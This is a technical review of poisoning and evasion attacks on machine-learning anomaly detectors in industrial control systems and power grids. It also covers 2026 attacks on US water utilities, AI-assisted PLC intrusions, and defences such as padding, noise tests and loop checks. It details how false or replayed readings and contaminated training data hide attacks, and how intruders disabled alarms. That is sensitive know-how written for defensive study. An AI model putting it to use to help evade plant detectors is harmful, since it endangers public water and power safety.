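Whether a longer window protects a detector depends on how the attacker adds the false data. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added all the false data to the training set at once, as someone with access to stored records could. Data prepared for a detector with a short window then usually worked against detectors with longer windows too.

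The same paper tested attacks in which the attacker was wrong about the detector. If the detector used a different training algorithm than the attacker expected, between 28% and 40% of the successful poisonings still worked. If it was a convolutional network instead of an autoencoder, none of the 70 combinations tested worked. The false data still reduced the convolutional network's residuals by a similar amount, so it weakened that detector without hiding the attack. Keeping the detector's design secret may help, but these tests used artificial signals and only one alternative network.

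### When the plant responds

For the 2022 paper, Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a running simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Its twenty controllers respond to every reading, so false data changes the process, which in turn changes the readings on other sensors. The attacker wanted to force a shutdown without triggering an early alarm.

All four attacks succeeded, each using four to eleven false sequences. Without poisoning, each attack had triggered dozens or hundreds of alarms. After poisoning, three triggered none, and the fourth triggered alarms only shortly before the shutdown, too late to help.

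But the attacker needed much more than a copy of the detector. The researchers had to predict how the plant would respond to each false reading, because a wrong prediction made the poison itself raise alarms. They also had to predict when the plant would shut down, and used more than 19,000 simulated cases to do so for one attack. Poisoning could also shut the plant down before the attack was ready.

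Kravchik and colleagues conclude that tests on recorded data don't predict how well poisoning works in a plant that responds. In this simulation, the plant's response made poisoning much harder but not impossible. They suggest that this plant's controllers may be unusually difficult to attack, so other plants might be easier.

### Attack records in the training data

Ozbek and colleagues studied the other route, in which attack records end up in the stored data used to build a detector. They trained eleven detectors on SWaT's normal data and contaminated it in three ways:

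- They added attack records chosen at random and treated them as normal.
- They added the attack records closest to the average of normal operation.
- They added random noise to some of the normal records.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. One percent is roughly 2,800 records, or about 46 minutes of data. The validation and test data stayed clean, and each score is an average over three runs. The last column of the table is the clean score minus the largest loss in any of the twelve tests.

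| Detector | How it scores a record | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based method | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
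| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding from a few shared directions | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based method | Distance to one of eight clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
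| Isolation forest | Random cuts needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre that leaves out outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that scored best when trained on clean data lost the most when that data was contaminated. Most of the loss occurred at low levels of contamination. With 1% random contamination, the sequence autoencoder fell from 0.881 to 0.440 and the nearest-neighbour method from 0.848 to 0.335. At their worst, the three neighbour-based methods scored between 0.20 and 0.22, which is no better than always raising an alarm. In some tests they missed more than 70% of attack records.

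The scoring rules explain most of this. The nearest-neighbour method scores a record by its distance to the fifth-closest training record. If the training data contains five records from a similar moment of the same attack, that distance is small and the record looks normal, however many normal records the data also contains. The method used 50,000 training records, so 1% contamination would put about 500 attack records among them, or roughly 14 for each of SWaT's 36 attacks. The other two neighbour methods also score a record using a small group of nearby records, so a few attack records can determine the result.

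PCA computes its directions from all the training records, so each record has little influence. The histogram method counts how often each signal falls into each of ten ranges, and adding 1% more records barely changes the counts. Isolation forest builds each tree from 256 records. At 1% contamination, only two or three of these would come from attacks, so they are still rare and easy to separate.

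Autoencoders fall between these groups. They also learn from all the data, but they are flexible enough to learn the added attack patterns alongside the normal ones. The ordinary autoencoder got worse gradually, reaching its low of 0.57 at 10% random contamination. The sequence autoencoder's sudden drop is harder to interpret. It learns from runs of 30 consecutive records, but the researchers drew the attack records individually, so some of those runs may have been sequences that no plant would produce.

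The robust covariance method leaves out some outlying records when it learns, but despite its name, it lost more than ordinary PCA.

At low levels of contamination, attack records close to the normal average usually did less harm than randomly chosen ones, although enough of them also made the neighbour methods fail badly. These records come from a narrow part of the attack data, so a detector trained on them can probably still catch other attacks. Noise had little effect, but the noise tested was mild, typically only 15% as large as each signal's ordinary variation. A sensor that is consistently wrong in one direction might do more damage.

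### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison uses one dataset, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more than others. The contamination came from the same attacks as the test data. Because the split ignored time order for all but one detector, a contaminated record in the training data could be one second away from a test record. The experiment shows what happens when a plant suffers an attack that the detector has learned as normal. It is much weaker evidence about whether one attack in the training data would hide a different one.

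Nobody optimised the contamination to defeat a particular detector either, so PCA's good result doesn't guarantee that it would withstand a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work outside industrial control in which poisoning distorted PCA detectors.

After each round of contamination, the researchers chose a new threshold using clean data with labelled attacks. This is their most generous assumption, because a plant would more likely choose the threshold from the same contaminated records. Suppose a plant has 100,000 supposedly normal records, 1,000 of which come from an attack, and its operators want alarms on no more than 100 of them. Even if the detector scores every attack record higher than every normal one, the threshold has to be high enough to let 900 attack records pass. The detector would then miss about 90% of a similar attack. PCA and isolation forest could fail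 in this way too.

### What robustness costs

A plant that chose PCA over the sequence autoencoder would give up 0.068 of F1 on clean data to avoid a possible loss of 0.442. Ozbek and colleagues think PCA and the one-class support vector machine offer the best balance in their tests. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the sequence autoencoder, which helps if a model needs frequent retraining. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in a classifier of grid events, whose simpler, linear version resisted poisoning better but was less accurate.

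Another possible downside is false alarms. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) studied a detector that checks the electricity use of 200 homes for falsified meter readings. The attacker falsified readings from some of the meters during training, without knowing the detector's design. This widened the range the detector treated as normal, so larger thefts later went unnoticed.

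Their defence changes how much influence each training point has when the detector learns its thresholds. Let s be a point's distance from a proposed threshold and β a chosen limit. With ordinary squared error, the point's influence is proportional to s, so a distant false point pulls hard. The Huber method caps the influence at β. The Cauchy method makes it shrink again for distant points:

influence = β²s ÷ (β² + s²)

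If β is 1 and a point is 10 away, its influence is 10 under squared error, 1 under Huber and about 0.1 under Cauchy. The table gives the average number of days between false alarms for the versions that weight errors above and below the threshold differently.

| Method | No poisoning | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 364 | 365 |
| Absolute error | 364 | 334 |
| Huber | 364 | 314 |
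| Cauchy | 45 | 115 |

Of these four, Cauchy limited undetected theft the most, but without poisoning it raised a false alarm about every 45 days. This is probably because it also ignores unusual but legitimate days and so sets tighter thresholds. The researchers assign a value of 364 when the test contains only one false alarm, so that figure is approximate. Poisoning made Cauchy's false alarms rarer, presumably by widening its thresholds, so fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean that a detector is working better.

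Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee recommend Huber, although Cauchy resists poisoning better, because poisoning is rare and operators would have to deal with Cauchy's extra false alarms every year. The small losses in their example support this choice. By their formula, hiding 100 watts at each of 120 of the 200 meters costs the utility about $35 a day. A water plant protecting a pump or a chemical dose might reasonably accept more false alarms.

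### Checking the training data

The simplest check is to leave data that raised an alarm out of training, and the detectors that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned already did this. It stops sudden changes but lets gradual ones through. Another is to filter outliers from the data before training. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* reports that one such filter had been tested only with simple models and might fail in complex settings. Removing bad records and retraining works well if the operator can identify them, which is usually the hard part.

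Ozbek and colleagues call for controls on the integrity of stored training data. Their experiment also suggests keeping a small set of trusted records, including staged attacks, where nobody who can edit the historian can change them, and testing every retrained detector on them before use. A fall in F1 from 0.848 to 0.335 would be obvious in such a test.

The same test could easily miss the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied, because that attacker tries to hide one attack while leaving the detector's behaviour on normal data unchanged. The poisoned detector might pass unless the trusted set included a similar attack. Catching a gradual change in the readings themselves would again take an independent measurement, such as a manual reading of the tank.

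## Could a real attacker do what the experiments assume?

An intruder who controls the point where a plant's readings come together could probably carry out some of the published attacks, including the crudest ones. Others need things very few intruders would have, such as recordings of earlier attacks on the same plant. Real incidents don't yet show whether attackers can evade learned detectors in practice. In 2026, attackers hid their actions from operators at American utilities, but there is no sign that they faced a learned detector.

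### Five assumptions

The strongest results each depend on at least one of these assumptions:

| What the attacker needs | A result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Control of many readings at once | Hiding an attack by replaying every sensor |
| Knowledge of the detector | White-box evasion of autoencoders |
| Free queries to the detector | The collapse of most detectors in Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark |
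| Recordings of past attacks | Evasion prepared on a copy of a supervised classifier |
| Knowledge of the future, or the power to change stored readings | Evasion of detectors that forecast from past readings |

Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, asked whether someone could carry out each of nine kinds of published attack in a running plant. Researchers had generally tested these attacks by adding false readings to a finished recording. An attacker in such a test can see every reading in the plant, change any of them instantly, and take unlimited time to compute.

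The review identifies practical obstacles to five of the nine attacks and no particular obstacle to the other four. One of the four is simple replay. Erba, who co-wrote the review, designed the other three with various co-authors, so the verdict isn't neutral. The review also doesn't count white-box knowledge as an obstacle, though one of the four attacks always needs it and another sometimes does.

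### Control of many readings

A recorded dataset holds all the readings in one file, but in a plant, which readings an attacker can change depends on where they are. Erba and colleagues describe an intruder at one PLC who can alter what that PLC sends but cannot see or change what neighbouring PLCs send to the SCADA server. An intruder close to the server could reach the readings from every PLC.

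The access that the experiments assume is much easier to get in a small plant. The large water facility that Urbina and colleagues recorded had 106 PLCs. A small town's waterworks may have only a few, and an attacker who takes over one of them could control a large share of the detector's inputs.

Power grids are at the other extreme, because their measurements come from substations spread over a whole region. *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2021) studied a neural network that predicts whether a grid will regain stable voltages after a fault, rather than one that detects attackers. The network uses one second of readings from just after the fault has cleared, because conventional simulations are usually too slow to give a prediction in time. Operators may act too late to prevent a blackout if the network wrongly predicts stability,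 or cut off customers unnecessarily if it wrongly predicts instability.

The simulated grid had 39 buses, and the network was right 99.5% of the time before any attack. Song and colleagues tried six ways of computing false voltages. When the attacker controlled 15 buses, accuracy never fell below 84.2%. With 20 buses, three of the methods cut accuracy to between 45.5% and 62.8%, not far from chance. The researchers conclude that, as a rule of thumb, an attacker has to compromise about half the buses. The false voltages also have to be computed carefully, since random changes within the same limits left accuracy at 99.3% even when made at every bus.

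The figure of one half comes from one grid and one neural network, and the limits on the attacker were already generous. The attacker could shift each voltage by up to 20% of its normal value, while a lasting deviation of 10% is enough to make a voltage unacceptable, so someone looking at the altered readings might well notice.

Song and colleagues think the hardest part for an attacker is the work that must be done in real time. Four of their six methods compute the false voltages from the true ones, so the attacker would have to intercept a full second of readings from every bus, work out the changes, and deliver the altered readings in place of the originals. The other two methods prepare the changes in advance, so the attacker doesn't need to see the true readings. Song and colleagues consider these two more credible than the other four, and about as credible as the false data that Liu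 and colleagues described for state estimation. That false data also doesn't depend on the grid's current readings.

They also dismiss an attacker inside the control centre, because someone who could alter every reading there could just as well alter the model's answer. The same objection applies to many of the plant experiments. An intruder with full control of a SCADA server may be able to silence the detector or delete its alarms, and would then have little use for carefully computed readings. The intruder might still use them for fear that a silent detector would attract attention.

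### Knowledge of the detector, and free queries

An attacker can steal the details of a detector months before using them. Song and colleagues therefore give little weight to the requirement that the attacker know the detector, and they regard secrecy as a weak defence. Four of their six methods still worked when the attacker had only a stand-in model. But the stand-in had the same design as the real model and learned from the same data, so the test is poor evidence about an attacker who has to guess. In Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning experiments, every attempt failed when the attacker guessed the wrong type of network. Buying the same product as the plant wouldn't fully solve the attacker's problem, because vendors train commercial detectors on each customer's own data.

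An attacker who has stolen a copy of the trained detector could plausibly query it without limit, since nobody at the plant can see what happens to the copy. Querying the working detector is much riskier. Any failed attempt can raise an alarm in the control room, and the attacker also needs some way of seeing whether it did. *Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, 2024) criticises studies that let the attacker make unlimited attempts without being noticed.

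This criticism matters for the benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, where the random forest's collapse depended on such queries.

### Recordings of past attacks

To copy a supervised classifier, an attacker needs examples of both normal operation and attacks, which Erba and colleagues judge unrealistic. The attacker would have to attack the plant to record those attack examples, and that could set off the detector they hoped to evade. Simulating the attack instead would be difficult without a good understanding of the process, because a model trained only on normal data is unlikely to predict how the plant behaves outside its normal range.

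The assumption probably persists because it is convenient. Datasets such as SWaT come with labelled attacks, and a researcher can give the attacker part of the dataset.

Mutua and colleagues do something similar, although their paper argues for realism. Their attacker is an insider with administrative access to a grid's network, who knows which measurements the detector uses but not what type of model it is. They split recordings from a small power-system test bed between the defender and the attacker, giving each side as many malicious records as normal ones. They say the insider could collect such data by listening to the network, but someone listening to a real grid's network would see almost no attacks.

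The random forest's accuracy fell from 84.7% to between 64.2% and 82.7%, depending on the attack method and the size of the changes. The experiment applied general-purpose methods to a table of electrical measurements and log entries, and the paper doesn't describe any check that real equipment could have produced the altered data. The insider is a credible attacker, but the experiment isn't much more realistic than those the paper criticises.

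Assuming that an attacker has recordings of normal operation is far more reasonable. Replay and the black-box attack in the 2020 experiments on BATADAL and WADI need only these recordings.

### Knowing the future or changing the past

Some attacks on forecasting detectors change readings that a live system would already have stored, a problem that is easy to miss when working with recorded data. Suppose a detector forecasts each flow reading from the previous ten, taken one second apart. At noon the attacker opens a valve and the flow jumps. To make the noon reading look expected, the attacker would want to have changed the ten readings before it, but the historian has already stored them.

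Erba and colleagues see two ways around this problem and think both are difficult. The attacker could rewrite the stored readings, which leaves the database inconsistent. Or the attacker could start changing readings before noon, which requires predicting how the flow will respond. Zizzo and colleagues took the second approach by giving their attacker an accurate model of the plant. Erba and colleagues doubt that many attackers could get such a model, because it has to be accurate under abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

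A patient attacker might be able to predict a simple process, such as roughly how fast a tank drains. The simulated chemical plant in Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning experiments was much harder to predict. Other attacks avoid the need for prediction by altering only the current reading, so the difficulty of predicting a process rules out some attacks but still leaves forecasting detectors exposed to others.

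### Evasion on an emulated network

Erba and colleagues also tested the attacks they thought feasible. They connected a simulation of the water network used in BATADAL to an emulated computer network, on which PLCs exchanged real industrial messages with a SCADA server. The attacker sat between the PLCs and the server, where the detector ran, and could send different false data to each. The water experiments suggest that this ability determines whether evasion works, and in this setup the attacker had it with realistic messages.

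The table gives the recall of the detector, an autoencoder, for five of the attacks on the process, first without concealment and then with three kinds of concealment. A dash means the researchers didn't test that combination.

| Attack on the process | Not hidden | Replayed values | Replayed messages | Computed readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank drained by a tampered PLC | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
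| Same tank drained through a false level reading | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Second tank overfilled through a false level reading | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| Third tank overfilled by a tampered PLC | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Fourth tank overfilled through a false level reading | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |

Most of these effects are small. In the 2020 tests on recorded data, the same kind of computed readings cut recall from 0.60 to 0.14. On the emulated network, they cut it from 0.86 to 0.81 in one case and from 1.00 to 0.80 in another. The two experiments used different attacks and different simulation runs, so the emulated network may not explain the difference. Still, the results on recorded data did not carry over to most of these attacks.

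Replay sometimes backfired, as it had on recorded BATADAL data. A shorter version of the attack on the second tank needed no concealment, because recall was already zero without it.

The lowest figure, 0.05, was partly accidental. When the attacker replayed whole messages for several signals at once, software errors on the network froze some readings while others replayed as intended. These errors made the attack harder to detect from physical measurements, which were all the detector saw. It flagged 5% of attack moments, the same as its false alarm rate in that test.

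The same errors might have helped a defender who was watching the network. Erba and colleagues suggest using traffic data this way but didn't test it. The idea is promising, because Hoque and colleagues' detector, which read traffic, caught most of the replay in its recordings. Erba and colleagues also point out that their dataset, which includes the traffic, could help researchers design attacks that evade both kinds of detector.

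Even this experiment gave the attacker one unrealistic advantage. For the computed readings, the simulation paused until the attacker had received all the data and finished altering it. A real plant wouldn't pause, but the 2020 trial on the physical WADI plant suggests that an attacker could compute the readings fast enough anyway.

### Do such studies make detectors look worse than they are?

Mutua and colleagues worry that the large number of papers on evasion gives the impression that no learned detector is reliable. They also note that fooling a model doesn't guarantee a successful attack on a real network, and that defenders who prepare for hypothetical threats may neglect more pressing ones.

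Critics have a point about the more elaborate results. An attack that combines white-box knowledge, control of every sensor and a perfect model of the plant gives an upper limit on the damage, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast. The studies of false readings also tend to leave out the work of breaking into the system and keeping access.

But the objection offers little comfort, because the simplest attacks also look the most feasible. These include the replayed or constant readings that fooled most of the detectors in *No Need to Know Physics*. Those results apply despite most doubts about the attacker's knowledge, but they still depend on the attacker having access to enough of the data.

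### How attackers have hidden from operators

Stuxnet is the best-known case of false readings in a working plant. It replayed recorded data, so operators saw something different from what the equipment was receiving. An attacker has therefore done this outside the laboratory, but the case is not direct evidence about learned detectors, because it deceived people looking at screens.

The attacks of 2026 used cruder methods. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies in April and updated in July, describes a group that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. Its victims included water, energy and local government organisations, and it got in through poorly protected PLCs exposed to the internet.

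Once inside, they changed the data on operators' displays. Their changes to the PLCs' programs disabled critical alarms and shutdown functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without any warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

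If the intruders falsified only the displays, a learned detector that took its data from the PLCs would still have received true readings and might have raised an alarm when the process left its normal range. If the PLCs themselves were sending false values, the detector would have received those too. The advisory doesn't make clear which of these happened, but it does show that disabling a plant's ordinary alarms can be enough to hide an attack.

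A larger wave came in late July. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation. The attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems nationwide in July, all exposed to the internet (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Officials suspected Iranian groups, but TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain in late August. In late November, KPRC AM 950's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026) reported a further warning.

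### AI-assisted attacks

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies published a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026). It describes attackers who used AI to write scripts for breaking into a common family of PLCs and disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes the attackers as unidentified, so they may not be the Iranian group from the earlier advisory. The agencies think the activity was mostly reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

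The disguise is a form of evasion, since the agencies believe it was meant to get past security teams. Unlike the evasion in the experiments, it hid a program rather than changes to a plant's readings. A script that looks like a monitoring tool may still connect from the wrong computer, or run at hours when no engineer would be working. The agencies recommend recording legitimate behaviour and raising an alarm when something departs from it, which is what many network detectors do. The agencies don't report that anyone has evaded such a detector.

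Both advisories also describe attackers studying a particular plant. According to the NSA and its partners, the intruders were reading data from PLCs to understand the plants they might later disrupt. The group in the FBI advisory had copied PLCs' programs to its own servers. Neither advisory mentions long recordings of sensor data, but this evidence makes the more modest assumptions about the attacker's knowledge easier to accept.

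Experts told Axios that AI had cut the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment, but hadn't fundamentally changed how they break in (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*). The same article cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown, and the wider power supply was unaffected. In the United States, the disruption also appeared limited, mainly to changes in water pressure and precautionary notices.

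In October, the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, which Sabin (2026) describes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, the best American one did so in 5.2% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, and it gave them information about the potential targets. It tested only the planning, so the results can't show how often the attacks would have worked. But its setup was fairly simple, and it expects a better one would have raised the scores.

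None of this tested evasion of a learned detector. If AI mainly reduces the expertise an attacker needs, the assumptions about attackers' knowledge should become easier to meet first. An AI model could help an attacker build a stand-in detector or a rough model of a plant. It is less obvious that AI would help an attacker reach half the buses of a regional grid, although faster break-ins would help with that too.

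### Has anyone evaded a learned detector in a real plant?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an attacker evading a learned anomaly detector in an industrial control system. Neither joint advisory describes one in its account of the attacks, or reports that any victim was running a learned detector. Stuxnet was discovered before most of the research on these detectors was done.

This is about what we would expect whether or not evasion is easy. Only 10% of respondents to the 2024 SANS survey used AI to secure their industrial systems. If the same share held for the hundred or so water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, about ten of them used AI this way. The true number is probably lower, because many water utilities are small and short of money, and a utility that leaves its PLCs open to the internet is unlikely to have bought an advanced detector before fixing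 that.

Cases of evasion could also exist without anyone knowing. Successful evasion raises no alarm, so investigators would have to work out afterwards that the detector had received false data. Even then, a utility has little reason to publish the finding. A plant whose detector stopped an intruder early might never mention it either.

The lack of cases therefore can't show that learned detectors resist real attackers, or that evasion is impractical. It does suggest attackers haven't needed to evade them. In 2026 they found PLCs on the open internet, and when they wanted to hide, they tampered with the displays and alarms that operators relied on. If learned detectors became common in such plants, the same attackers would probably target them too. Future incidents would be far more informative if investigators published whether the victim had a detector, what data it read and whether it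 raised an alarm.

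## Which defences make evasion harder?

Several defences sharply reduce the success of published attacks, but nobody seems to have tested the best-scoring ones against an attacker who fully adapts to them. Measurements the attacker can't reach and safety devices that work without any detector should offer stronger protection, though this view is based more on engineering reasoning than on experiments.

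### Hardening the model

One option is to make the existing detector harder to fool. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, tried this with a neural network that reads 186 power-flow measurements from a simulated 118-bus grid. The detector normally caught 98.6% of false data, but only 0.9% to 18.9% when the attacker tried to evade it. The attacker knew the detector and the grid model, controlled 75 to 90 of the meters, and also had to pass the grid's residual test.

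They then tried three defences that researchers had developed mainly for image classifiers:

- *Defensive distillation* trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of on plain labels, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. This suits images, where the attacker has to keep the changes too small to see. A grid attacker can simply make larger changes. Recall never exceeded 58% and fell below 5% in several tests.
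- *Adversarial training* adds altered false data to each batch of training data and labels it as false. Recall rose to 62–69% when the attacker controlled 90 meters, but it was only 6–15% with 75 meters, for reasons that aren't clear. Training took about 650 seconds instead of 10.
- *A second network* that tries to recognise altered data never learned to do so. All the false data has to obey the grid's equations, so the altered and unaltered versions looked almost the same.

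In Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training didn't protect the detector at all.

Li, Yang and colleagues proposed *random padding* instead. The system adds zeros before and after the real readings, in an arrangement it picks at random each time, and the network learns to work with all of the arrangements. An attacker who tailors false data to one arrangement will usually face another. If m is the number of readings and P is the number after padding, there are P − m + 1 arrangements. The expected recall is therefore

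1 − 1 ÷ (P − m + 1)

With 186 readings and four added zeros there are five arrangements, so by the formula the detector should catch 80% of the altered data. The measured results didn't match this closely, because changes tailored to one arrangement sometimes worked in others. Recall on the altered data still rose a lot, while recall on ordinary false data fell only slightly, to about 95%. But some of the attacks that got through injected larger errors than they had without the defence, which Li, Yang and colleagues treat as an open problem.

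A follow-up, *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, June 2026), replaces the zeros with made-up readings. For each snapshot, a model ranks the readings by how much they matter to the detector's decision. The system then draws random values from the usual range of the least important readings and adds them to the input. The table gives the share of altered false data that each defence caught on four simulated grids with 14 to 300 buses.

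| Defence | Share caught under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 30–40% |
| Distillation | 40–48% |
| Adversarial training | 59–64% |
| Padding with zeros | 93–95% |
| Padding with made-up readings | 92–96% |

The new padding did better than zero padding on two grids and worse on the other two, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from the extra work. Three of the paper's references also list placeholder names such as "Author, A.", which is another reason for some caution.

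There is less evidence for *smoothing*, which averages each reading with its neighbours in time. It should dampen small, rapid changes, which may be why one network in Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark kept a high recall, although it also raised many false alarms. Averaging can't remove an error that stays constant or grows slowly, and it can blur a short attack.

### Why the attacker in a test has to adapt

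A defence can stop an attack without removing the weakness that the attack exploits. Many attacks search step by step for changes to the detector's input that lower its anomaly score. If the defence disrupts that search, the attack fails, but changes that would fool the detector still exist, and another attacker may find them with a better search.

Distillation followed this pattern. It performed very well in 2016 against several typical attacks on image classifiers, but a stronger attack broke it in 2017. The same happened in research on poisoning, where Kravchik and colleagues succeeded in 2021 against a kind of detector that had seemed resistant the year before.

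In a fair test, therefore, the attacker knows about the defence and can design a new attack. Li, Yang and colleagues did this for distillation and adversarial training by computing new attacks against each defended network. Their test of padding was weaker because they didn't try an attack designed to work across many arrangements. They point out that such an attack is possible, but that it would take more effort and probably be weaker.

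Riya and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and its training data but not the padding. They argue that padding with made-up readings is safer than padding with zeros, because an attacker who knew about the zeros could exploit them. Their experiment can't show whether this is true, because no attacker in it knew about either kind of padding. They expect the defence to hold against an adaptive attacker but leave testing this to future work.

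### Structure that is hard to copy

Other defences check for features of genuine data that an attacker would struggle to reproduce. Meter noise is one example, since Xiao and Weng's false data seemed to contain too little of it. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, October 2026) presents a detector based on this shortage of noise.

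In the three attacks studied, a neural network learns from past recordings and generates a complete set of false measurements. The network is trained to keep its squared error low, which it does best by outputting the average of all the readings that could go with its input. Random meter errors mostly cancel out in an average, so the false data contains too little noise. This is hard to see in the raw readings, because changes in demand move them much more than noise does. It is easier to see after state estimation, which subtracts the readings expected from the best-fitting state of the grid and leaves mostly noise.

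The standard test raises an alarm only when J, the weighted sum of squared residuals, is too large. The new test also raises an alarm when J is too small. Its limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of J in normal data, which were 25.0 and 59.7 on the 14-bus grid. The median J was 40.2 for normal data and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the three attacks.

The new test caught 89–93% of the false data on the 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, while the standard test caught at most 5%. Both raised false alarms on about 4% of normal snapshots. The new test's detection rate fell to 70–88% when the meter noise had an unusual distribution or when errors in different meters were related.

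Ordinary anomaly detectors failed on the same residuals. An isolation forest caught at most 0.5% of the attacks, and an autoencoder and a one-class support vector machine caught at most 6%. These detectors flag points far from the normal ones, but the attacks' residuals were unusually close to the centre, so the detectors missed most of the attacks despite the clear trace in the data.

A false-alarm rate of 4% is also too high for a control room, because with a new snapshot every four seconds it would produce about 860 false alarms a day. On the larger grid, a much stricter lower limit might have little downside, because the median J was 355 for normal data and no more than 16 for the attacks.

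The test's main weakness is that it applies only to measurements that a neural network has generated from scratch. The false data that Liu, Ning and Reiter described in 2009 leaves the real noise in place, so this test would miss it too. Liu, Wu and Liu checked whether a less fully trained generator could pass both tests. Whenever it evaded the standard test, the new one still caught at least 73% of its false data. But they exclude attackers who try to restore the missing noise, who matter most once the defence is public.

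### Checking loops in the grid

A grid operator knows how the lines connect, while an attacker who has only recordings has to infer it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, use this advantage. Their test depends on the fact that the differences in voltage angle around any closed loop of lines add up to zero, just as a walker who follows a circular path returns to the starting height. In the linear grid model, the angle difference along a line is its power flow multiplied by its reactance, a fixed property of the line. So for every loop:

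sum of (flow × reactance) = 0

Flows that run against the chosen direction count as negative. Suppose three lines with equal reactance connect points A, B and C in a triangle. If 20 megawatts flow from A to B, 10 from B to C and 30 directly from A to C, the sum around the triangle is 20 + 10 − 30 = 0. If an attacker changes the second reading to 16, the sum becomes 6.

The operator doesn't need accurate reactances, because the test estimates the weights for each loop from recorded flows. Short loops help because they leave fewer weights to estimate. For a loop of c lines and T recorded snapshots, the expected squared error is approximately

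noise variance × (1 + (c − 1) ÷ (T − c))

With 200 snapshots, a loop of four lines gives an error 1.5% above the noise. Fitting the whole 118-bus grid at once would give an error about 143% above the noise, by the paper's equivalent formula.

The table gives the range of F1 scores against four attacks that don't use the grid model. The middle column is for a similar numerical method that doesn't use the layout.

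| Grid | Without the layout | Loop test |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.30–0.32 | 0.44–0.50 |
| 30 buses | 0.57–0.60 | 0.92–0.96 |
| 57 buses | 0.72–0.76 | 0.99 |
| 118 buses | 0.94–0.99 | 1.00 |

Larger grids have more loops to check, with 7 independent loops in the 14-bus grid and 69 in the 118-bus grid. Knowing the layout helped most on the two middle-sized grids. On the smallest grid, a forecasting network beat the loop test against two of the four attacks.

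These scores are probably optimistic. The test sets its threshold by splitting the scores in a recording into a low group and a high group, which assumes that the recording contains an attack. If there were no attack, it would still split the scores and raise false alarms. The loops also express the same equations that the standard residual test checks, so false data that obeys the equations passes both tests. The standard test's scores of only 0.16 to 0.75 on the same attacks are therefore surprising, though the choice of threshold may explain part of the gap. None of the four attacks had been adapted to the loop test. The test also can't be used on a network without loops.

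### Tracking the state of the process

The cumulative-sum rule in the worked water-tank example ignores any error smaller than its allowance for noise. Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, showed on the SWaT test plant that an attacker trying to make a tank overflow could exploit this. The attacker gave the PLC and the detector the same false level readings, which never raised the sum. This result supports the suspicion that small, steady errors can get around the physical constraints that defeated Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker, at least when the detector checks only one tank.

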